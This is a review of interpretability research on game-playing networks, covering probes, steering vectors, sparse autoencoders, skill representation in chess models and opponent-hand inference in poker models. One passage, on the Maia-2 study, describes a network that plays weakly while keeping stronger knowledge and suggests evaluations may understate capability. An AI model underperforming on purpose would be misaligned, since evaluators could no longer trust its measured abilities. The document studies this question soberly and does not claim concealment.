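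Splitting data by game prevents a different kind of leak. Li and colleagues divided individual positions at random into training and test sets. Consecutive positions in a game are almost identical, so a probe that memorised one could do well on the other. Nanda and colleagues and Garg tested on whole games that were not used to train the probe, and the "mine/yours" result held. If the variable describes a player, the test set should also contain new players. The test set in the Overcooked study of partner speeds had none. Changing the random seed is no substitute for new data. Cao and colleagues found that a new seed replaced about 80% of their games, but the replacements came from the same small part of the file.

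The remaining control is to limit the probe's capacity, for example by making it linear. Hewitt and Liang also shrank their nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which cut its accuracy on random labels from 92.8% to 80.6% and on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that memorisation is part of knowing a language, and that a simple probe is more likely to misjudge what a model has learned. The Othello results partly support them, since the nonlinear probe found the board when the linear one had missed it. But only a linear probe with better labels showed what form the representation had. A researcher can run both kinds of probe and treat a large difference between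 their results as a reason to reconsider the labels.

### A 90% accurate probe that adds almost nothing

All the numbers in this example are invented. A programmed opponent makes 1,000 bets against a poker network, and 150 of them are bluffs. A linear probe on the network's activations, trained on other hands, correctly classifies 900 of the bets as bluffs or honest bets.

| Predictor (invented results) | Correct out of 1,000 |
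|---|---|
| Always answer "honest" | 850 |
| Linear probe on an untrained copy | 880 |
| Linear predictor given the network's card and the betting | 895 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 900 |
| Exact calculation from the opponent's programmed rule | 940 |

The probe's 90% accuracy is five points above the 85% available without using the network, and the input-only predictor accounts for 4.5 of those points. Even a perfect player cannot identify every bluff, so the highest possible accuracy is 94%, calculated exactly with Bayes' rule as in the Kuhn poker example. The probe therefore recovers (90 − 89.5) / (94 − 89.5), or 11%, of the gap between the input-only predictor and that maximum.

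Even those five extra hands may be luck. Suppose the probe and the input-only predictor disagree on 65 hands, and the probe is right on 35 of them and the predictor on the other 30. If a coin toss decided each disagreement, the two scores would typically differ by about √65, or 8 hands. So the result is no evidence that the network represents anything about bluffing beyond what the betting shows directly.

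A low score can be just as misleading. Garg proves that the gap between floor and ceiling can close in two ways. If the opponent bluffs only with very large bets, the bluff is identifiable from the input alone, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If the opponent bets identically with every card, the bet carries no information about the card, so the ceiling falls to the floor. In both cases a probe cannot show that the network infers anything, however well the network plays.

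### Changing the board inside the network

In symbols, steering along a direction *d* is

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where α sets the strength. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues used the probe's "mine" direction for that square as *d* and added it at every layer. Li and colleagues, who had only a nonlinear probe, instead adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the board they wanted.

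The test compares the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on a target board, which differs from the original position in one square. That difference must change which moves are legal, because otherwise the network's predictions should stay the same whether or not it uses the representation. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, check this for every case and divide *d* by its length so that α is comparable across squares. If the target board has *N* legal moves, the researcher takes the network's *N* most likely moves and counts the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

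Without intervention, the predictions contained about 2.7 such errors per case. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12 over 1,000 cases, and simple addition reduced it to 0.10. Nanda and colleagues could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors. On boards that no legal game can reach, Li and colleagues' method reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the legal moves for those boards, so this result is strong evidence that it computes its moves from the represented squares.

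Li and colleagues got their best results by editing from the fourth layer to the last. Edits to earlier layers disturbed activations that did not yet represent the board reliably, and edits to only the last layers left the network too little computation to find the new moves. When they edited only one layer, the next sometimes restored the original disc. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, caution that editing all eight may be unnecessary. They trained networks on pairs of Othello variants and found that directions from the standard game could steer a network's board representation in a variant almost as well as the variant's own directions. A similar test for an opponent model would use a direction found with one opponent when the network plays another.

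An edit can also have side effects, because the same 512 numbers encode all 64 squares. The error count reflects some of these, since it includes moves anywhere on the board. The researcher should also run the probes for the other 63 squares after the edit, and repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length to see how much damage an arbitrary edit of that size does. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing other squares, but it did not clearly reduce errors.

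Successful steering shows that the network uses a representation, but the network may use other information too. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Steering still worked in those positions, so the network may have more than one way of finding legal moves.

Spare routes are especially misleading when researchers delete a direction instead of adding one. If play does not change, they may conclude that the network did not need the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can be wrong. Suppose a network stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. If that copy is deleted, the probe can no longer read *y*, but a new probe can read the second copy. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting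 the probe's direction removed almost a third of the accuracy, yet a newly trained probe could still read the depth perfectly. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. A researcher who deletes a "bluff" direction should therefore train a new probe before interpreting the result.

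The same tools apply to variables less tangible than discs, such as player skill in chess networks. With activation patching, they also apply to the future moves that the chess engine Leela considers.

### Scoring features found without labels

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) need a way to judge its features. Board games provide one, because a program can list the board properties those features should represent. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess network and as many on Othello-GPT, and scored them in two ways.

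Coverage measures how well single features match single facts. For each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", the researchers found the feature that best predicted it and recorded that feature's F1 score, then averaged the scores over all the facts. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from the features together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers listed for each feature the facts that held at least 95% of the time when it was active. They then rebuilt the boards of another 1,000 games from the active features alone.

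On Othello, the best SAEs scored 0.52 for coverage and 0.95 for reconstruction. SAEs on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.27 and 0.08, and linear probes on the trained network scored 0.99 on both. Reconstruction can be high while coverage is low because many features respond to a configuration of several squares rather than a single square. Cao and colleagues add that the scoring code leaves out empty squares but still divides by the full number of facts. This caps Othello coverage at 0.667, so the 0.52 may understate how well the SAEs did.

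The scores are lower for facts closer to strategy. For forks, in which one chess piece attacks several valuable ones, the best coverage was 0.38 and reconstruction 0.13, while a linear probe reached 0.68. A researcher who finds no "bluff" feature in an SAE therefore cannot conclude that the network doesn't represent bluffing. The scores can also be too high. An SAE on the chess network's first layer scored 0.01 for reconstruction when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares and 0.52 when they counted them, because early in a game the length of the text so far is enough to guess that most pieces have not moved.

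### Detecting illegal moves

Most of this work concerns what is on the board at one moment. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also reflect whether a move breaks the rules. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the other player could legally make. For the probes, they took 800 games and replaced a legal move with an illegal one, keeping the earlier moves the same. A linear probe on the activations at that move had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it scored a random illegal move above a random legal one 94% of the time. Comparing legal moves with other legal moves gave 0.49, which confirms that the design itself did not favour the probe.

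They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations *z* travel between consecutive moves,

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,

and compares this with legal games at the same move number. Unusually short steps after a move suggest that it was illegal. The AUC was 0.68, or about 0.75 when the researchers measured the distance between SAE features instead. At the threshold they chose, the detector still flagged 37% of the legal moves used for comparison.

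For research on deception, the matched design may be more useful than the detector. Two games that differ in one move are a good model for two negotiations that differ in one promise. A detector that needs no labels also helps when nobody can label intent reliably, but without labels it is harder to know what it detects. In random play every legal move is equally likely, so only illegal moves are surprising, and the detector may be responding to surprise rather than illegality. Cao and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the network uses the signal.

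Their probe did worst on moves to occupied squares. This is odd enough to deserve a follow-up, because those moves repeat a square already in the move list and so are the easiest to spot from the input. A bluff would be even harder to detect this way, because it is a legal move and, against an opponent who bluffs at a steady rate, not a surprising one.

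## Player skill in chess networks

Human chess players differ in skill, unlike the random players in Othello-GPT's main training set, and a beginner and an expert often choose different moves in the same position. Some networks that predict human moves have to infer a player's strength from the moves so far. Others receive it as an input, so a researcher can vary it while keeping the position and network the same.

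Chess websites express strength as an Elo rating, a number they calculate from a player's results. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 500 points gives 95%.

### Skill inferred from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games from Lichess. The text contained the moves but not the players' ratings. The larger network chose a legal move 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300.

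The first probes predicted White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, by which time the players have had a chance to show their strength. The predictions were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. But most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, and a constant guess of 1725 would be within 175 points for all of those. The paper does not report the average error of this guess, so it is unclear how much of the probe's accuracy came from the network. Players with similar ratings are also hard to tell apart from one game, since a 1700 player often plays as well as a 1900 player for 30 moves.

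Karvonen therefore dropped the middle of the range and trained probes to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. Accuracy was 90.5% for the 16-layer network and 69.3% for an untrained copy. For the 8-layer network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. These results are much better evidence that training produced information about skill, but only about large differences in skill. Any player in the upper group would expect to score at least 95% against any player in the lower one. As in Othello, an untrained network is a weak baseline. A simple predictor given the opening moves and the number of pieces each side had lost might do much better than 69%.

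It is also unclear whose skill the probe detects. The label was White's rating, but Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that Lichess games between players of similar strength vastly outnumber uneven ones. White's rating therefore predicts Black's, and a probe could succeed by detecting the general standard of play. A better test would use games between mismatched players and train one probe for the rating of the player to move and another for the opponent's. The Othello results are a good reason to use those labels instead of White and Black.

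The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, but the board probes were most accurate at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network and layer 6 of 8 in the smaller one. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and some candidate moves while it separately estimates skill, and that the skill estimate affects which move it selects in the final layers. Layer-by-layer accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the probes on the untrained networks also improved with depth. Karvonen does not explain that improvement.

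### Steering with a skill vector

To find out whether the network uses its skill estimate, Karvonen built a "skill vector" *v* in two ways. One was to average the activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtract:

*v* = mean(*x* | strong) − mean(*x* | weak).

The other was to subtract the probe's weights for the weak class from its weights for the strong class:

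*v* = *w*(strong) − *w*(weak).

The difference of averages includes everything that tends to differ between the two sets of games, such as the choice of opening. The probe's vector includes only what helped the probe tell the two classes apart, so it may leave out part of what the network uses.

The network then played Stockfish's lowest level with a multiple of *v* added to or subtracted from its activations at several layers. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves. The table shows the scores over 5,000 games, with *v* computed as the difference of averages.

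| Network and start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The improvements are more convincing than the declines because few disturbances would make a network play better, while many would make it play worse even if it still made legal moves. After random moves, the vector multiplied the 16-layer network's score by 2.6.

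The skill vector helped much less from the normal start than after 20 random moves, perhaps because random moves lead the network to predict the moves of weak players, which the vector corrects. The network's task is to continue the game as its players would, and people who reach a chaotic position have usually played badly. In support of this explanation, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. This is limited evidence on its own, because the probe had only two possible answers and had learned them from human games, but it is more persuasive in combination with the steering result.

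In games from the normal starting position, the network's skill estimate needed less correction. A score of 69.6% against an opponent rated about 1300 corresponds to a rating of roughly 1440, while the average rating in the training games was 1690. The network was already predicting the moves of players stronger than itself, and raising its skill estimate could not give it ability it lacked. The gain of 2.7 points may also be slightly inflated, because Karvonen tried various layers and intervention strengths and reported the best results.

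From randomised positions, the probe's vector raised the larger network's score to 42.2%, almost as high as the 43.2% with the difference of averages. The gap was wider in the smaller network, at 24.7% against 31.3%. The paper states that the difference of averages was more successful in every test, but in its own figures, the probe's vector weakened play more from the normal start, reducing the scores to 7.9% and 3.8%, compared with 11.9% and 5.5%. It is probably worth trying both vectors when studying a new variable.

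These experiments show that the network uses its skill estimate to choose its own moves, but not that it has a separate estimate for its opponent. The vector was present at every character of the game, including Stockfish's moves, so it would have changed estimates for both players. The network's own play improved, as one would expect if the vector mainly sets which kind of player the network imitates.

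### Skill supplied as an input

The Maia networks, developed by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere to predict human moves, do not have to infer the players' ratings. The original Maia was a set of nine networks, each trained on players at one level. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network that receives the position and the ratings of the player to move and the opponent. Each rating falls into one of 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Maia-2 receives no earlier moves, so its only evidence of a player's past mistakes is what the current position shows.

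Maia-2 first processes the board without using the ratings. The result then passes through two transformer blocks. In each block, every token (a vector that here describes some aspect of the whole board) has a query, which determines how much information it takes from the other tokens. The ratings change these queries. Tang and colleagues join the learned vector for the mover's rating, *e*ₐ, to the one for the opponent's, *e*ₒ, and multiply the result by a matrix. This is the same as multiplying each vector by its own half of the matrix:

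*Q*′ = *Q* + *e*ₐ*W*ₐ + *e*ₒ*W*ₒ.

The two ratings therefore make separate contributions, and a researcher can change one without the other.

Maia-2 predicts more mistakes when given a low rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is because its activations contain less information about the position, or because it uses the same information differently. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder at the lowest rating and switches once, at some higher rating, to the best move. The study defines a blunder as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

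Jiao and colleagues then wrote a program to label 172 simple facts about a position. Most concern threats to particular squares, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks, pins (a pinned piece cannot move without exposing something more valuable behind it), open files and danger to the king. They trained a separate linear probe for each fact at each rating and after each block. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical fact its standard deviation across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating still reached about 93% on activations from the lowest, so the network stores these facts in almost the same form at every level.

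Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The first stage does not receive the ratings, so its output is identical for a beginner and an expert, and only two blocks process that output before the probes read it. A different result would have required the ratings to remove information already in that output, which they mostly did not do for these 172 facts.

The ratings may make a difference for more complex judgements. Tang and colleagues had earlier trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. After the transformer blocks, these probes were more accurate when Maia-2 received a higher rating, while probes for simple facts, such as whether the player had two bishops, hardly changed. This is compatible with the later results of Jiao and colleagues, because all 172 facts they tested follow directly from the current board. They leave multi-move plans and long-term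 judgements for future work.

### A simulated weak player that retains strong knowledge

The probes show that the information survives at low ratings, but they don't show that it is enough to find the best move. To test this, Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which converts 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. They trained a separate layer for each of the 71 facts that had enough suitable positions. The new layers learned to choose the best move at every rating, and the researchers tested them on new positions.

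In another experiment, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the second block and found the features that best predicted each fact. They amplified these features while Maia-2 chose a move, and compared the results with those for randomly selected features. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating supplied | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
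|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer closed most of the gap between weak and strong play. Output layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% accuracy in the lowest band. The activations at low ratings must therefore contain enough information for a single linear layer to select the best move in most of these positions.

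However, this does not mean that the network had already identified the best move and then suppressed it. For each fact, the researchers selected positions in which the best move dealt with that fact and the low-rated prediction ignored it. If the fact was a badly defended piece on e5, the new output layer could do well by learning to capture on e5 whenever possible. At all but the lowest ratings, a layer trained for one fact did worse on average than the original layer on positions selected for other facts. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer recovers specific knowledge, but each layer may instead have learned a rule that works only for the positions chosen to train it. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to train the same kind of layer on the output of Maia-2's first stage, before the ratings have any effect.

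A related limitation of the steering experiment is that the researchers knew which fact mattered in each position and amplified the features for that fact, so the intervention itself gave Maia-2 information about which fact was relevant. The experiment still showed that those features affect the choice of move, since amplifying random features helped very little. Amplifying the relevant features changed the average accuracy of the fact probes by less than one percentage point, so the extra good moves probably came from greater use of information that was already present.

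Both experiments suggest that Maia-2 can simulate a weak player while retaining knowledge that would support stronger play. Jiao and colleagues infer that testing other AI systems under one set of instructions may understate what they can do. They add that their results do not show that language models work the same way, or that a model performing badly is concealing anything.

In the Sally-Anne test, an observer has to keep an object's true location separate from where someone else thinks it is. Modeling a chess player's beliefs similarly requires representing both the threats on the board and which of them the player has noticed. Maia-2 represents threats that a weak player will probably miss, but there is no evidence that it also represents whether the player has noticed them. It might simply give threats less weight when the player's rating is low. A probe for "this player will overlook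 the threat" would not distinguish between these explanations, because it could succeed by detecting the move that Maia-2 is about to predict.

Supplying a high rating has limits too, much like adding the skill vector from the normal starting position. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network that receives both players' ratings followed by all the moves so far. In online games where Allie was set to match its opponents' strength, it performed at only about 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. It reached 2528 when it could also search through possible continuations, with more search where a person would think for longer. A high rating therefore can't make up for calculation that a network lacks, though a low rating can make it play below its ability.

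### Where the rating has its effect in Maia-3

Maia-3 receives ratings in a different form. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a transformer with one token for each square of the board. They attach two rating vectors to every token, one for each player. The vector for a rating *k* is a mixture of two learned vectors:

*e*ₖ = γ*e*(weak) + (1 − γ)*e*(strong), where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000.

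The mixture is 86% "weak" at a rating of 700 and 50% "weak" at 2500. Equal increases in rating therefore move the input equal distances along a straight line.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) uses this input to study where in the network the rating has its effect. The version of Maia-3 in the study has 8 layers with 16 attention heads each. A head moves information between tokens, which here represent squares. At each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed the output of each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed.

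If |Δₗₕ| is the size of the change after removing head *h* in layer *l*, the "causal centre of mass" is

*C* = Σ *l* × |Δₗₕ| / Σ |Δₗₕ|,

where both sums include all the heads and the layers run from 0 to 7. This is the average layer of the heads that affect the move, weighted by the size of their effect. As an invented example, suppose that only two heads matter. Removing one in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6, and removing one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2, so *C* = (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2)/0.8 = 2.75. If the effect of the layer-5 head grows to 0.6, *C* rises to 3.5, although the layer-2 head does exactly what it did before.

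The main experiment used forks of the king and queen. Litman examined positions in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, so a different choice of move could not explain any change. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the centre of mass moved 0.52 layers deeper for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces, but the steps were far from equal. For knight forks, 0.56 of the 0.88 layers came between 700 and 1200, even though the rating vector had moved less than a third of the way to its position at 2500.

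As in the invented example, some heads had more influence at higher ratings while others changed little. One head in layer 2 had about the same effect on forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect.

As the rating given to Maia-3 rises, the centre of mass moves deeper for bad moves as well as good ones, with an extra shift for some tactics. Litman measured blunders to test whether the shift came only from Maia-3 becoming more confident in good moves. Blunders in the same positions became less likely as the rating rose, but their centre of mass still moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. In the full set of knight forks, the centre of mass moved 0.85 layers, compared with 0.34 for the best other move in the same positions. The layer at which a fork's score reached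 75% of its final value, a second measure that did not involve removing heads, also moved deeper as the rating rose.

This fits the Maia-2 result, since both studies found that the rating changes how a network uses what it computes. But the studies looked at different networks, and the centre of mass does not show what any head represents. *Fork around and find out* (2026), an earlier post by Litman, reports that a head in Maia-3 had looked like a detector of knight forks but mainly suppressed pointless knight moves. Removing a head shows that it matters for a move, but many functions could produce the same change in the move's score.

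A network given a player's rating can still infer more about the player. Maia-3 also receives the previous seven positions. In its 5-million-parameter version, adding these raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. Monroe and colleagues think the history probably provides information about the player. Two players rated 1200 may have different weaknesses, and their recent moves may reveal them.

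### A model of the opponent, or a setting for whom to imitate?

In all these networks, the best-supported role of skill information is to determine which kind of player the network imitates. It would count as an opponent model only if it described the other player and affected the predicted move for that reason.

The experiments inside Maia-2 cannot separate the skill of the player being imitated from the skill of the opponent. Jiao and colleagues always gave both players the same rating, so raising it from below 1100 to above 2000 changed both. The Maia-3 study also treats the rating as a single number, although the released Maia-3 engine has a separate setting for each player.

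Some behavioural evidence shows that Maia-2 uses the opponent's rating, though much less than the mover's. Changing only the mover's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% when only the opponent's rating was changed. Tang and colleagues included the opponent's rating because people may play more cautiously against stronger opponents and take more risks against weaker ones. They also gave extra weight in training to games between mismatched players. No published work appears to have varied the opponent's rating alone and examined what happens inside the network.

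Such an experiment should begin by testing how Maia-2 uses the opponent's rating. Finding the rating in the activations with a probe would show very little, because the network receives it as an input. A researcher could hold the position and the mover's rating fixed, supply each of the 11 opponent ratings in turn, and collect the positions in which the predicted move changes. Even if the move changes in only a few per cent of positions, a million positions would provide tens of thousands of examples.

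An opponent's rating also carries information about the mover's skill. A player rated 1500 who regularly faces opponents rated 1900 may be improving quickly and already play better than 1500. Maia-2 could learn this pattern from its training games and use the opponent's rating to adjust its estimate of the mover's skill. Its predicted moves would then change with the opponent's rating, even if it had no representation of how the opponent was likely to reply.

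Traps would help to separate the two explanations. A trap is a move that wins if the opponent replies badly and loses ground if the opponent replies well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trap gives a 90% chance of winning if the opponent falls for it and 30% if not, while a solid move gives 55% either way. If a weak opponent falls for the trap 60% of the time, its value is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66,

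so the trap is the better move. If a strong opponent falls for it 10% of the time, its value is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36,

and the solid move is better. A network that allows for the opponent's likely reply should predict the trap more often as the opponent's rating falls, at least if the human players it imitates make the same allowance. A network that is only adjusting its estimate of the mover should instead change its predictions in the way that a small change to the mover's rating does. The researcher can measure that directly, by looking for a mover's rating that reproduces the same changes while the opponent's rating stays fixed.

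For each position, the researcher would next subtract Maia-2's activations with a strong opponent from those with a weak one, then average the differences over many positions. They would do the same for the mover's rating. If the two average differences point in nearly the same direction, Maia-2 probably has one general setting for the standard of play. If they point in different directions, the researcher can add the average opponent difference to the activations in new positions. This should make traps more likely where one is available and have little effect elsewhere. As a control, the researcher would instead add a vector of the same length in the mover-rating direction.

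This would still test only how a network uses a rating it is given. To test whether a network infers an opponent's strength, a researcher could give Allie a false rating. Allie receives the moves so far as well as the ratings, so the researcher could enter a beginner's rating for the opponent and then supply 30 moves of expert play by that opponent. If Allie's predictions for the opponent gradually came to match those it makes with the true rating, it would have used the moves to correct for the false one.

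## Opponents' hidden cards in poker and rummy

In chess, both players see every piece, so a network has to infer only what the players are like. In card games it also has to infer what they hold, and the two problems are linked. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand 30% of the time and bets with 80% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is

P(strong | bet) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

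If the opponent instead bluffs with half of their weak hands, it is

P(strong | bet) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 41%.

The two cases have the same bet and deck and differ only in the bluffing rate, which changes the better guess from "strong" to "weak".

A player facing a stranger has to estimate the stranger's hand and bluffing rate together. Suppose the cautious opponent and the frequent bluffer are equally likely at first. The cautious one bets 38% of the time and the bluffer 59%, so a single bet raises the probability that the stranger is the bluffer to 0.59 / (0.38 + 0.59), or 61%. The probability of a strong hand is then about 49%. A player needs to identify the type of opponent to exploit its weaknesses, but not to play an equilibrium strategy.

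### What the probe should predict

The game's log records whether the hand was strong or weak, so a probe can learn from that label, but its accuracy is hard to interpret. After a bet from the cautious opponent, always answering "strong" is right 63% of the time, and nobody can do better without seeing the cards. Comparing the probe's output with the correct probability of a strong hand, 63% or 41%, is more informative. If the opponent is a program, the researcher can calculate this probability from its rules. If it is a language model, the researcher can give it each possible card in turn and record how likely it would have been to take the action it took, as Sobotka and colleagues did in Kuhn poker.

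The bluffing rate needs a separate label, because a probe for the hand could succeed by responding to bets alone. A good test would keep the current hand the same and change only the earlier hands against this opponent, so that they show a cautious player in one version and a frequent bluffer in the other. If the network correctly combines the bet with the earlier hands, the probe's estimate after the same bet should fall from about 63% for the cautious player to about 41% for the bluffer. If the estimate doesn't change, the probe has found a response to betting that doesn't depend on who is betting.

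It also helps to measure uncertainty and error separately. Murphy (2026), in *InfoChess*, does this for a chess variant in which players score points by guessing the location of the opponent's hidden king. If *p* is the correct distribution and *q* is the player's belief, the average surprise on learning the truth is the cross-entropy

H(*p*, *q*) = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*),

where H(*p*) is the uncertainty that even a perfect observer would have, and D is the extra cost of a wrong belief. Suppose the correct probability of a strong hand is 63% but the network's estimate is 41%. The two beliefs are almost equally uncertain, at 0.95 and 0.97 bits, so a measure of uncertainty alone would not reveal the mistake. The cross-entropy would, because it is 1.10 bits instead of 0.95.

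Murphy trained a transformer to predict the king's location from 10,000 games between two kinds of simple agent. The model's uncertainty predicted its errors well in most matches, but less well against a stronger agent trained with reinforcement learning. A card probe trained on one kind of opponent could fail in the same way on another.

### An explicit model of cards and style

Poker researchers were calculating such beliefs long before anyone probed a network for them. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, kept uncertainty about the cards separate from uncertainty about the opponent's strategy. They wrote the strategy as β, a list of the probabilities of folding, calling and raising in every situation. When a hand ends in a showdown, the opponent's cards *D* become visible, and the probability of what happened is proportional to

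∏ᵢ β(*b*ᵢ | *D*, *z*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is the opponent's *i*th action and *z*ᵢ is the public information at that point. When someone folds, the cards stay hidden, and the program adds up this product over every hand the opponent could have held. Bayes' rule then combines the evidence from all the hands with a prior belief about strategies.

A player who folds therefore learns less about the opponent. In the example above, seeing the opponent bet and then show a weak hand raises the probability that the opponent is the frequent bluffer from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.14), or 71%. If the player folds and never sees the cards, the probability rises only to 61%. Southey and colleagues found that an earlier program, which relied on observed frequencies, could come to treat its opponent as always having the winning hand. It could then fold so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected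 this error.

For full-size Texas hold'em, an expert reduced a strategy to ten numbers. Five describe the opponent's play, including how often they bluff relative to the equilibrium rate and how often they play a strong hand as if it were weak. The other five describe how the opponent thinks the program plays. In Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting, the program sampled 1,000 strategies and updated their probabilities as it played. Against an equilibrium opponent, one strategy became far more probable than the rest in fewer than 20 hands. This happened partly because there were only 1,000 candidates, and the best of them can soon look far better than the others without being close to the opponent's actual strategy.

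Folded hands also make it harder to label data for a probe. A simulator records every card, but records of real games often omit the cards of players who were not called. A probe trained only on showdowns would have no examples of successful bluffs, because a bluff succeeds by making the other player fold.

### A network trained on poker records

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) applied the Othello approach to poker in *Emergent World Beliefs*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The simulated players acted on their estimated chance of winning and on randomly chosen habits, such as how readily they raised and how often they bluffed. The researchers blanked out parts of each record, and the network learned to fill them in.

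They probed for two properties. The first was hand rank, the category (such as a pair or three of a kind) that a player's private cards form with the shared cards. A linear probe identified it with about 80% accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer with about 98%, usually choosing among four categories. The second was equity, a player's chance of winning as estimated by simulation. For this test the records showed only player one's private cards. A nonlinear probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the simulated values, accounting for about 35% of the variation. Both properties were easiest to read in the early layers.

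Neither hand rank nor equity identifies an opponent's hand. Hand rank follows from cards the network receives as input. Equity depends on what the other players might hold, but if the simulation deals their cards at random, their betting doesn't affect it. A network could therefore produce both results without inferring anything from bets.

It is also unclear how much the network computed and how much the probe did. Early activations still carry much of the raw information about which cards are in the record, and a nonlinear probe could learn that two kings make a pair. Kamel and colleagues report no results for an untrained network or for a predictor that uses only the input. In Othello, the comparison with an untrained network made the nonlinear result convincing. Kamel and colleagues also report no intervention, although an appendix describes editing activations along probe directions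 as part of their research programme.

The same appendix contains an argument that linear probes should be enough. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability of each hidden state *s*, and let *v*(*s*) be the probability of some future event *F* in that state. Then

P(*F*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *v*(*s*).

For example, if the cautious opponent bets and would call a raise with 90% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones, the probability of a call is 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.2, or 64%. This is a weighted sum of the beliefs, so if the activations store the beliefs linearly, a linear probe can read the prediction. Equity is a prediction of this kind, but Kamel and colleagues report only a nonlinear probe for it. A comparison with a linear probe would have tested their theory directly.

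They connect their results to a 2024 finding by Shai and others about transformers and hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and produce visible symbols. Shai and others recovered the geometry of the belief states from a transformer's residual stream. In Kuhn poker, for example, a belief about the opponent's card consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one card. A player who holds the 2 knows that the opponent has the 1 or the 3, so their belief lies on the edge between those two corners.

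Kamel and colleagues saw triangular patterns when they reduced their network's activations to two dimensions, and suggested that the corners may represent certainty about a hand rank. But any three clusters of points form a triangle in such a plot. Hand rank is also an odd thing to be uncertain about, since the visible cards determine it. A more convincing test would calculate the correct probabilities for an opponent's cards after each bet, fit a linear map from the activations to those probabilities, and check the map on new hands.

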